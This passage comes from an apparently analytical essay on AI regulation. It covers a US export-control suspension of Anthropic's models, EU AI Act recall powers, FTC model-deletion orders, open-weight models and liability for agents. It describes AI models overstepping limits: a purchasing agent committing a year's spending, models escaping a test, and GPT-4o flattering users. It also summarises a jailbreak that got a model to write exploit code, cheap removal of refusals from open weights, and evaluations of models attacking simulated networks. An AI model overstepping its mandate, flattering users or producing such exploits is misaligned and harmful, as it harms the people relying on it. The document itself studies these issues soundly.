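Switching a model off also doesn't undo what users have already done with it. If someone has used it to find a flaw in a bank's software, they still know about the flaw. Harmless users lose the model too. The firm that sells the CV-screening tool, for instance, would have to find another model and test its tool again.

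### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, on Tuesday, 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order from the US government at 5:21 pm Eastern Time that Friday. The order required it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

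The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The Commerce Department had used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. These controls also cover "deemed exports", such as giving a foreign engineer in California access to controlled technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

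Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software lost access to it too. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for programs that called the model under another name or switched automatically to Anthropic's latest model. The firm also warned that a foreign employee's use of the model through an in-house tool could count as an export.

European users lost access along with everyone else. Two days later, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but that measures of this kind "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, 2026).

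### The jailbreak that prompted it

Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code that showed how to exploit one of them. Other companies had also warned the Commerce Department about jailbreaks, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

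The government's letter gave no details of the concern, and Anthropic at first received only verbal evidence. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow, essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them. Anthropic later reported that every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The company argued that if such a finding justified a recall, developers could hardly release any new models, because nobody can yet build safeguards that withstand every jailbreak.

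Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to lose. But it made the right comparison, the one Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, which is how much the model adds to what an attacker can already do. If Haiku 4.5 could do the same, then on this evidence Fable 5 added nothing.

The government may have worried more about the next jailbreak than about the flaws Amazon found. Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. An official who thought one was close might have wanted to act before it appeared. Anthropic replied that testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding one, and that it monitored use so it could shut down an attack that succeeded.

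### How the models came back

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed barred, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. That order makes sense only if the most important consideration was who would use the model.

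The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day, after about two and a half weeks. According to a Financial Times report cited by Engadget, Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the ban because Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" in the models. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to tell it quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to set aside computing power for government tests. It is unclear which of these promises the government had demanded.

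The repair was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic trained it to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, which it stops in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic has started drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for future cases. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. A scale like this could help a government decide when to act. But the companies drafting it sell the models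 or access to them, so they have an interest in setting the bar for a recall high.

### Export control in place of safety law

Export control law is a strange way to recall a product, because it governs who receives a technology rather than how safe it is. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a French hospital from it. American users lost access too only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign ones.

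The order also came without published reasons or a stated test of how dangerous a model has to be, which made it hard to separate security concerns from political motives. Earlier in the year, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the order as further punishment. Dean Ball, co-author of the Carnegie paper on regulating companies, said he couldn't tell whether the order targeted Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security. Others replied that a company that advertises its model as too dangerous to release shouldn't be surprised when a government believes it.

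Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this done through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". Members of Congress have proposed bills on blocking releases. Without such a law, the government asked for cooperation before it gave orders. Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

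Despite its faults, the order worked within hours. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, so it applied to use inside the company, where it is doubtful whether the AI Act's duties apply.

The government barred both products even though Amazon had bypassed the safeguards of only one. That makes sense if the danger lies in the model they share. But the repair that satisfied the government changed the system and not the model, since the classifier sits outside the model. A rule that only let regulators approve or ban the model would not have allowed that outcome. If regulators had looked only at the finished products, they might have treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as unrelated, although jailbreaking one gives an attacker something close to the other.

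### What the European Commission can order

The European Commission can take a model off the market under the AI Act itself. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to use a series of powers over providers of general-purpose models, each more intrusive than the last.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information. According to the Commission's official summary of *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through a programming interface or to the source code. The Commission has also adopted an implementing regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, on how it carries out evaluations and imposes fines.

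The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", request a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores such a request can be fined, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The maximum fine is the same as the CV firm's, and it also applies to giving misleading answers and refusing access for an evaluation (official text in the European Commission's *Article 101*).

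Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for a recall, even though a recall is far more drastic. In practice, the EU's general principle of proportionality would require the Commission to show that no milder measure would be enough. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments on a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

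Providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on market surveillance, as the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* confirms. Under that law, an authority must give its reasons and normally allow a company at least ten working days to respond before it acts, though it can skip the wait in urgent cases. Anthropic had no such opportunity in June. The Commission would need weeks under the ordinary procedure to do what the Commerce Department did in an evening, and that delay is a disadvantage if an attack is already under way.

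A recall by the Commission would apply only in the EU. A developer could probably comply by blocking users there, as OpenAI blocked Italian users of ChatGPT in 2023, and keep offering the model elsewhere. Blocking by country is much easier than blocking by nationality, so a European order would be less likely than a nationality-based one to shut a model down worldwide.

The Act defines "recall" only for AI systems, although Article 93 uses the term for models too. Nobody has tested how recalling a model would affect the companies that build on it. Recalling the CV tool would affect one firm and its customers, but recalling the model it is built on would stop every product in the EU that depends on that model, including those whose providers had broken no rule and had no part in the proceedings.

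### From questions to a threat

The AI Office is small for such a job. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, counted 38 extra people for the Office as a whole, who may be mostly the same people as the 36 in its evaluation unit. The Commission can also interview companies' employees, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. That channel could be more useful than extra staff if someone who saw a test go wrong uses it.

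The first requests for information went out in August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Most of the questions seem to have been about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026). A company that doesn't answer gets a second request, and can be fined if it ignores that one too.

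Virkkunen didn't name the companies, but she said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among those left out. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the Office's informal talks to continue alongside the formal powers. Such talks can settle a technical question faster than a formal case, but they leave outsiders little way to know what a company promised.

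On 11 September, six days after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the German-language wiki, Regnier told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". In extreme cases, he added, "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned recall in connection with specific incidents. On 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

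No such order appears to have followed by early December 2026, when the Commission had yet to open even a formal investigation.

Even if the Act covers models that escape from a test, recall would be a poor remedy for these incidents. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never on sale, so there is nothing to recall. The public versions of other models run with safeguards that the tested versions lacked, and taking them off the market would hurt customers without making the next test safer. Changing how OpenAI tests its models would be more useful. The Commission could try to secure commitments to such changes in a dialogue, or request the changes as risk mitigation, but only after an evaluation.

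### When a company takes back its own update

When a model disappears, it is usually because the company decided to remove it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the chatbot had become excessively flattering and praised almost any plan, however bad. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

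OpenAI then explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. Some of its testers had felt that the new version was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release, and users in a trial had seemed to like the update, so the company released it.

A regulator could not easily have acted as fast as OpenAI. Flattery is hard to define in a technical standard, and no single conversation would have counted as a serious incident. OpenAI could see the complaints, understood the cause within days and still had the old weights. Users hardly noticed an interruption, because they got a different version instead of an error message.

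This kind of rollback works only if the earlier version is better in the respect that matters and the company wants to restore it. In the GPT-4o case, angry users and bad publicity pushed OpenAI to roll back the update, but they can also push a company to bring back a model it has removed. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 to make room for GPT-5, so many people protested that it restored the model for paying customers within days. A company or regulator that removes a popular but harmful model may face the same pressure, which is one reason to settle the criteria for a recall in advance.

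### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further than a recall by making companies destroy models. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept photos it promised to delete when users closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos.

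In 2022 the FTC and the Justice Department reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app for children. The company had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. It had to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

In these cases the remedy for a wrongful activity was aimed at the models it had produced. The FTC didn't need to show that the models were inaccurate or dangerous. It reasoned that a company shouldn't keep the benefit of data it had no right to use, and deleting only the photos would have let Everalbum keep a face-recognition model trained on them. An order like this can also deter better than a modest fine, because the company loses the product.

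Deleting the model is a remedy that suits small, specialised models. A general-purpose model learns from trillions of words. Unlawfully collected data may be a tiny part of them, but the developer usually can't remove its influence without retraining. Deletion would destroy a product worth billions of dollars, and everything customers had built on it, because of a small share of the data. European data protection authorities can also order a model's erasure, but Italy's took lesser measures against ChatGPT.

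Deleting a model does little about dangerous abilities, because the developer can train an equally capable replacement on lawful data. A recall on safety grounds leaves the weights with the developer. Anthropic still had them throughout June, and a thief who had stolen a copy would have had them too. The authority also largely has to take the company's word that it has obeyed a deletion order. Everalbum had to confirm in a sworn statement that it had deleted everything, but a company could keep a copy of a model's weights on a hard drive.

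## What can either approach do once the weights are public?

The US government could shut down Claude Fable 5 in an evening because Anthropic kept the weights on servers it controlled. Six weeks later, on 27 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). Anyone can now download, retrain and run K3, so a government can't shut it down by giving Moonshot an order.

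A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the controls it would have over a hosted service. It can't recall the copies, see how people use them, ban abusers or add a new classifier, as Anthropic did to get Fable 5 back on sale. Anyone with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), cutting the refusal rate of the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, from about 95% to between 3% and 6% cost an estimated $4,400.

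### How capable is Kimi K3?

Moonshot launched K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, through its own website and programming interface on 16 July and promised to publish the weights within eleven days. In its launch post, the company ranked K3 below Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but above the other models it had tested. Demand overwhelmed Moonshot's computers, and the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch, according to Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). Publishing the weights let other companies run K3 on their own machines, so the model could spread much further than Moonshot's hardware allowed.

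The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking skills before the weights came out. In one of the two experiments in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the best open model until then. But K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, which the strongest models achieved with about 20 of the 41 flaws.

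The other experiment used a simulated company network, where going from first access to complete takeover took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models got past step 28. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the result suggests that K3 can attack small, poorly protected businesses, but it is weak evidence that K3 could attack a well-guarded bank. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

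The institutes published their findings on 23 July. Neither had the power to delay the release, and Moonshot published the weights on schedule four days later.

K3 is close enough to the best closed models that defenders have only months to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months before it, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In September, only five months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, according to a House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report published with the House's select committee on China.

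### Which rules applied to K3

China's rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China. They apply to Moonshot's chatbot there, but not to a copy of the model that a Brazilian company runs for Brazilian customers. The American export controls that stopped Fable 5 govern what leaves the United States, so they don't cover K3, which came from abroad. The Commerce Department has put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts what others may sell to the company, but Americans can still download Zhipu's models.

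The EU AI Act reaches further. It counts direct download as placing a model on the market, so a developer in Beijing becomes a provider under the Act when it offers its weights to Europeans.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of open-source models have fewer duties than other providers. Article 53 exempts them from drawing up technical documentation and informing downstream firms, and Article 54 exempts those outside the EU from appointing a representative there. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 2 exempts open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to disclosure duties. The EU's new product liability rules also leave out free software supplied outside a commercial activity. Lawmakers reasoned that publication already provides much of the transparency the paperwork is meant to provide, and they did not want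 to burden volunteers and small research groups.

To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and architecture under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models exclude licences that allow only research or that require large users to obtain a separate commercial licence. K3 may well fail this test. TechInformed reported that Moonshot released it under a custom licence. In its announcement, reproduced in *Kimi K3开放日* by the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻, the company promises free use inside companies and in products for end users, but refers everyone else to the licence terms.

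These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk. Their providers have all the duties in Articles 53 to 55, including testing and incident reporting, even if the licence is completely open. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Recital 112 explains that early notice is especially valuable for open models because compliance may be harder after release.

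K3's size alone doesn't show whether it is above the threshold. The model consists largely of small sub-networks called experts and uses only 16 of 896 for each fragment of text. If nearly all its weights are in the experts, about 50 billion weights are active for each fragment. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per fragment, so K3 would have crossed the threshold after about 33 trillion fragments. That much training is plausible for a model of this size but not certain. The Commission could also designate K3 because of its abilities or its number of business users.

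### What a recall could still do

If the Commission ordered Moonshot to recall K3, the company could cut off European customers of its own service, remove the files from its download page and stop supplying updates, but copies already downloaded would stay where they were. The order would bind only Moonshot, but a bank or an insurer would probably drop a model that the Commission had called too dangerous for the market, if only because its lawyers and auditors would insist.

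A recall would also make it somewhat harder for newcomers to get the model. The K3 download is 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重* (2026), so it takes about a dozen of Nvidia's H200 chips just to hold the weights in memory. Few people own such equipment, so most would have to rent it from a supplier. Criminals who had already copied the weights and had somewhere to run them would lose nothing. A recall would therefore mostly take a useful tool away from people who obey the law.

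### One third of the original computation

Suppose the firm that makes the CV-screening tool downloads an open model and trains it further on past job applications. Under the Commission's guidelines, the firm would count as the provider of a new model if this training took more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The threshold is indicative rather than binding, and the firm's duties as provider would cover only its modification.

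If a developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model with 50 billion active weights, anyone who modifies the model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than 10^25 FLOP. If the CV firm trains three times on 10,000 applications of 1,000 fragments each, it processes 30 million fragments. At six operations per weight for each fragment, that takes 9 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the threshold. The table compares this with larger modifications. The costs are based on renting a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for $2.50 an hour.

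| Modification | Computation (FLOP) | Share of original | Approximate cost | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 job applications | 9 × 10^18 | 0.00003% | $16 | No |
| A $4,400 training run | 2.5 × 10^21 | 0.008% | $4,400 | No |
| A large programme of further training | 6 × 10^24 | 20% | $10 million | No |
| A very large one | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | $21 million | Yes |

A modifier often can't find out how much computation it took to train the original model. If it can't estimate the figure either, the guidelines instead use a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model.

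The rule is a sensible way to decide who writes the documentation, since a company that has spent $21 million retraining a model probably knows more about the result than the original developer does. It is much worse at identifying dangerous changes. The second row of the table is roughly the cost of removing most of the refusals from Zhipu's model, and a modifier could repeat that more than 3,000 times before becoming a provider.

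The CV firm keeps its duties for the hiring tool however little it trains the model, because those duties depend on the tool's purpose. But someone who strips the safeguards from a model and posts the result online for fun has used far too little computation to become its provider, and the original developer never made that version. This gap exists even though the boundary is clear, whereas Sun and colleagues blamed such gaps on unclear boundaries.

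### Can the law regulate only uses?

Opponents of rules on models argue that the law should instead deal with what people do with them, because nobody can unpublish weights. In their view, a duty to build in safeguards achieves little if the next person can remove them. An authority can't inspect copies it doesn't know about, but it can see some harmful uses, such as an unlawful rejection, a fraud or a break-in.

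Regulating use works well for the CV tool. An employer that runs K3 on its own servers has the same duties towards applicants as one that rents a closed model, and the authority can identify it, find it and fine it. Applicants don't need to know which model the employer used, and the authority doesn't need to find every copy of the weights.

Regulating use works much less well against people who don't want to be found. Someone who runs a model on a private computer has no account to suspend, and no company logs the conversations. The AI Act's deployer duties don't cover personal and household use, and neither does the GDPR. Lawmakers had good reasons for this, since few people want inspectors checking what they write with a chatbot at home.

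But suppose a man uses a downloaded image model at home to make intimate pictures of a colleague. While he keeps them to himself, probably neither regime covers him. The Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that publishing personal data to an unlimited audience online is not a household activity, so the GDPR applies if he posts them on a public website, but by then the colleague has already suffered the harm the law was supposed to prevent.

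Criminal law has no general exemption for things done at home, but the police have to identify a suspect to enforce it. In late September and early October 2026, a hacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source security-testing tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The laws against breaking into banks applied but did not prevent the attack, and DeepSeek could not have prevented it either if the attacker ran a private copy of the model.

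Rules on use work for most of what people do with open models, and for nearly all commercial use. They fail for the rare user who wants to cause serious harm and knows how to hide. How much that matters depends on how much damage such a user can do. A regulator can tolerate a few undetected spammers, but one undetected person with a model that can break into hospital networks could do far more harm.

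### Companies in between

Regulators can find the companies that stand between the developer and the anonymous user. Most people get open weights from a few websites, chiefly Hugging Face. These sites can refuse to host a model, require users to identify themselves before downloading it, or take down versions with the safeguards removed. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service that learns of illegal content must act quickly or lose its protection from liability. It is untested whether a file of weights becomes illegal content because its developer broke the AI Act. People can also share the file elsewhere, so removal works best in the first hours after publication.

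Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, are a better point of control for the largest models because few people own the hardware to run them. A provider can check customers' identities and cut off those it catches attacking others. But it usually can't see what customers compute without reading their data, which would alarm the banks and hospitals that use the service. People can also run smaller models on a good home computer, without using the cloud.

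Companies that use models in their work are easy to find, and governments can refuse to buy from them. In June 2025 American lawmakers from both parties proposed keeping Chinese AI out of federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism (SecurityWeek, *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*). In 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, drafted a contract clause on AI. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the revised version, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that the government could restrict Chinese models through procurement but that banning them outright was "ultimately impossible" (quoted on Slashdot).

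### The House report on Chinese models

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the two House committees, started the investigation in April and published their report on 20 November 2026. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) uses three American companies as examples. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool Cursor on one of Moonshot's models, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

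IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Airbnb and DoorDash had no contract with any Chinese developer and had paid none. A government that looked for Chinese models in company accounts would therefore miss them. The lawmakers add that a company can rename a model, adapt it and pass it on inside other products, so buyers may not know which model they are using. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models over the preceding year.

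The report has 12 recommendations. The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver, and out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want a standard for recording where a model came from, an "AI bill of materials" listing a product's components, and systematic testing of Chinese models. Finally, they propose an American programme to build competitive open models, as Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

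Most of this regulates buyers and users, as one would expect once the weights are public. The records of origin may be the most useful part, because a rule against using a model can't work if nobody knows which products contain it. They would also help warn a model's users when researchers find a fault in it.

The chairs compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, which American phone networks bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. DoorDash's answers suggest that models are easier to replace. The company estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system would take up to six months, but said it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately.

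The recommendations partly confuse two dangers. A ban based on origin makes sense if the worry is dependence on China or hidden faults in the models. The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. But the ban works through federal contracts, so it does nothing about an attacker who has downloaded a capable model. The proposed American open models would carry the same risk, since anyone could remove their safeguards too.

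### Before publication

The argument for regulating only uses shows that rules on a model lose most of their force once its weights are public, but not that they are useless before then. If anything, releasing weights deserves more scrutiny than launching a hosted model, because a release can't be reversed. An authority that allows a hosted model too early can still order it off the market, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5, but it can't correct the same mistake with open weights.

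K3's release shows how such a check might work. Moonshot ran the model as a hosted service for eleven days before publishing the weights, and two government institutes got useful results in only part of that time. A law could require a hosted period like this for the most capable models, with independent tests that include attempts to remove the safeguards. The developer could then publish the weights unless the model added a lot to what attackers could already do with other open models. By the institutes' figures, K3 was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best closed models, so regulators might reasonably have disagreed about whether to allow its publication.

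The test should be narrow, because openness has benefits. AISI points out that organisations can run open models privately without sending data to the developer, adapt them to their own tasks and pay only for computing power. A hospital, for example, could summarise patient records without letting them leave the building. Researchers need access to the weights for some kinds of safety work. Nobody can take an open model away from its users, whereas companies that had built on Fable 5 lost it overnight in June because of a dispute that didn't involve them. Some of the loudest objections to open models come from competitors. Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, has called a world dominated by open models "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI earns much of its money from closed models.

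Developers can also make a model less dangerous before they publish it. In October Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This protection should last longer than training a model to refuse, because an attacker would have to teach the model the missing skill instead of making it willing to use one it has.

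But K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot's post on Kimi, so it may have kept some of what K3 learned about hacking. Anyone who wants the old abilities can still download K3.

The same problem arises between companies. If Moonshot holds a model back, Zhipu may publish an equally capable one a month later, so a rule on publication protects people only if it binds every developer near the frontier. American and European authorities can test Chinese models and keep them out of public contracts, but they can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model's weights. The Chinese government can, and the House committees say it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

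## Who answers for what an AI agent does?

An agent can order goods, send emails and change files, whether it runs on a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 or on a rented closed model. People usually read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, which gives them a chance to catch mistakes. An agent acts on its own output, so its user may not notice a mistake until a bill arrives.

Suppose the office manager of a small architecture practice tells a purchasing agent to keep the printers supplied with paper and toner for up to €300 a month. A software firm sells the agent, which runs on another company's model. The agent compares suppliers, exchanges messages with one supplier's sales agent, accepts a discounted annual contract and pays €3,480 in advance from the practice's account. That comes to €290 a month, but the manager never meant to let the agent commit a year's spending at once.

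The software firm didn't choose this goal, because the manager typed it in after the sale. The manager didn't foresee the steps the agent would take. Those steps ran through the systems of the software firm, the model's developer, the supplier and the bank, and each company probably saw only part of what happened.

Users often complain that agents do more than they were asked to. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts and labels 43% of them as overeagerness. About four in five of the reported incidents did little or no damage, and 3.4% were severe. Nobody has verified the reports, a language model sorted them, and people rarely post about an agent that did its job, so the figures don't measure how often agents misbehave.

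### What is the purpose of an agent that can do anything?

The AI Act has no category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions cover them, since an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system. The ban on harmful manipulation already applies to agents, and since August their providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. The high-risk rules will later apply to agents with a high-risk use. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and is seeking outside help evaluating their safety.

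Agents fit easily into the definitions, but whether the high-risk rules apply depends on the purpose that the provider declares before the sale. If the software firm sells its agent for office purchasing, the agent falls outside all eight areas in Annex III, however much money it can spend.

If the firm advertises the same agent for any office task and the manager asks it to rank job applicants, it is unclear whether the firm was already the provider of a high-risk system or the practice has just become one. The same question arises for the employer that uses a general chatbot to rank CVs. If the practice is now the provider, the manager's single request has obliged the architects to write a technical file on software they can't inspect.

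The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body that promotes open standards for agents, advises companies to review an agent's risk class whenever they change its purpose, tools, data access or the people it affects. That is reasonable for a company that reconfigures its agent a few times a year. But a general assistant gets a new purpose with every instruction, and nobody will do a legal review before each one.

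Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell (2025), in *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act*, argues that general-purpose models break the link between purpose and risk class because they can perform tasks that nobody anticipated. What an agent can access might be a better basis for the rules than its purpose. The software firm knows at the time of sale whether its agent can read files, send messages or spend money, and an assessor can test whether a spending limit holds. The AI Act lets the Commission consider autonomy and access to tools when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk, but the Act doesn't classify systems by what they can access.

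The transparency rule also has a gap. According to AAIF, an agent that communicates only with another machine doesn't have to say it is AI, so the practice's agent and the supplier's agent could agree the contract without either disclosing it.

### Who is the controller when one agent calls another?

The GDPR handles changing purposes better because the controller must have a purpose for each use of personal data, not just one purpose before a sale. Buying toner involves little personal data, but the same agent might book a trip for an architect who uses a wheelchair. It would take her name and passport number from the staff files and tell a hotel's booking agent that she needs a step-free room.

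The practice is the controller, because it decided that she should travel and that the agent should book. The software firm is its processor, and so is the model's developer if it runs the model on the firm's behalf. The hotel is a separate controller, because it keeps guests' details for its own purposes. The agents have no legal role, since only a person, a company or a public body can be a controller.

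Data protection authorities have taken the same position. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office said in a January 2026 report on agentic AI that organisations are responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems. Spain's authority said in guidance the following month that the organisation that decides to use an agent remains responsible for it.

The rules are harder to follow when an agent chooses which outside services to use. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor may bring in another processor only with the controller's written authorisation. If that authorisation is general, the processor must tell the controller about each new processor so that the controller can object. An agent that finds a translation service online and sends it the architect's itinerary has brought in a new processor with no contract and no time for an objection. The software firm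 would be in breach, and it would have to answer to the practice for whatever the translation service did with the data. The firm can avoid this by letting the agent call only services on an approved list, though this makes the agent less useful.

If the translation service keeps the itinerary to train its own model, it becomes a controller for that use. A 2019 Court of Justice judgment suggests how to divide responsibility in such cases. Fashion ID, an online clothes shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards. By analogy, the practice would be responsible for its agent sending the itinerary, but not for the training.

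Responsibility is clearer under these roles than under the AI Act's risk classes, but the practice must also be able to prove that it complied. It can log everything its own agent sends out, but it can't see what the hotel's agent passes on to others.

### Does safety depend on the model or on how people deploy it?

Lawmakers choosing between duties for developers and duties for the companies that deploy agents need to know which has more influence on how an agent behaves. Researchers have studied the influence of both.

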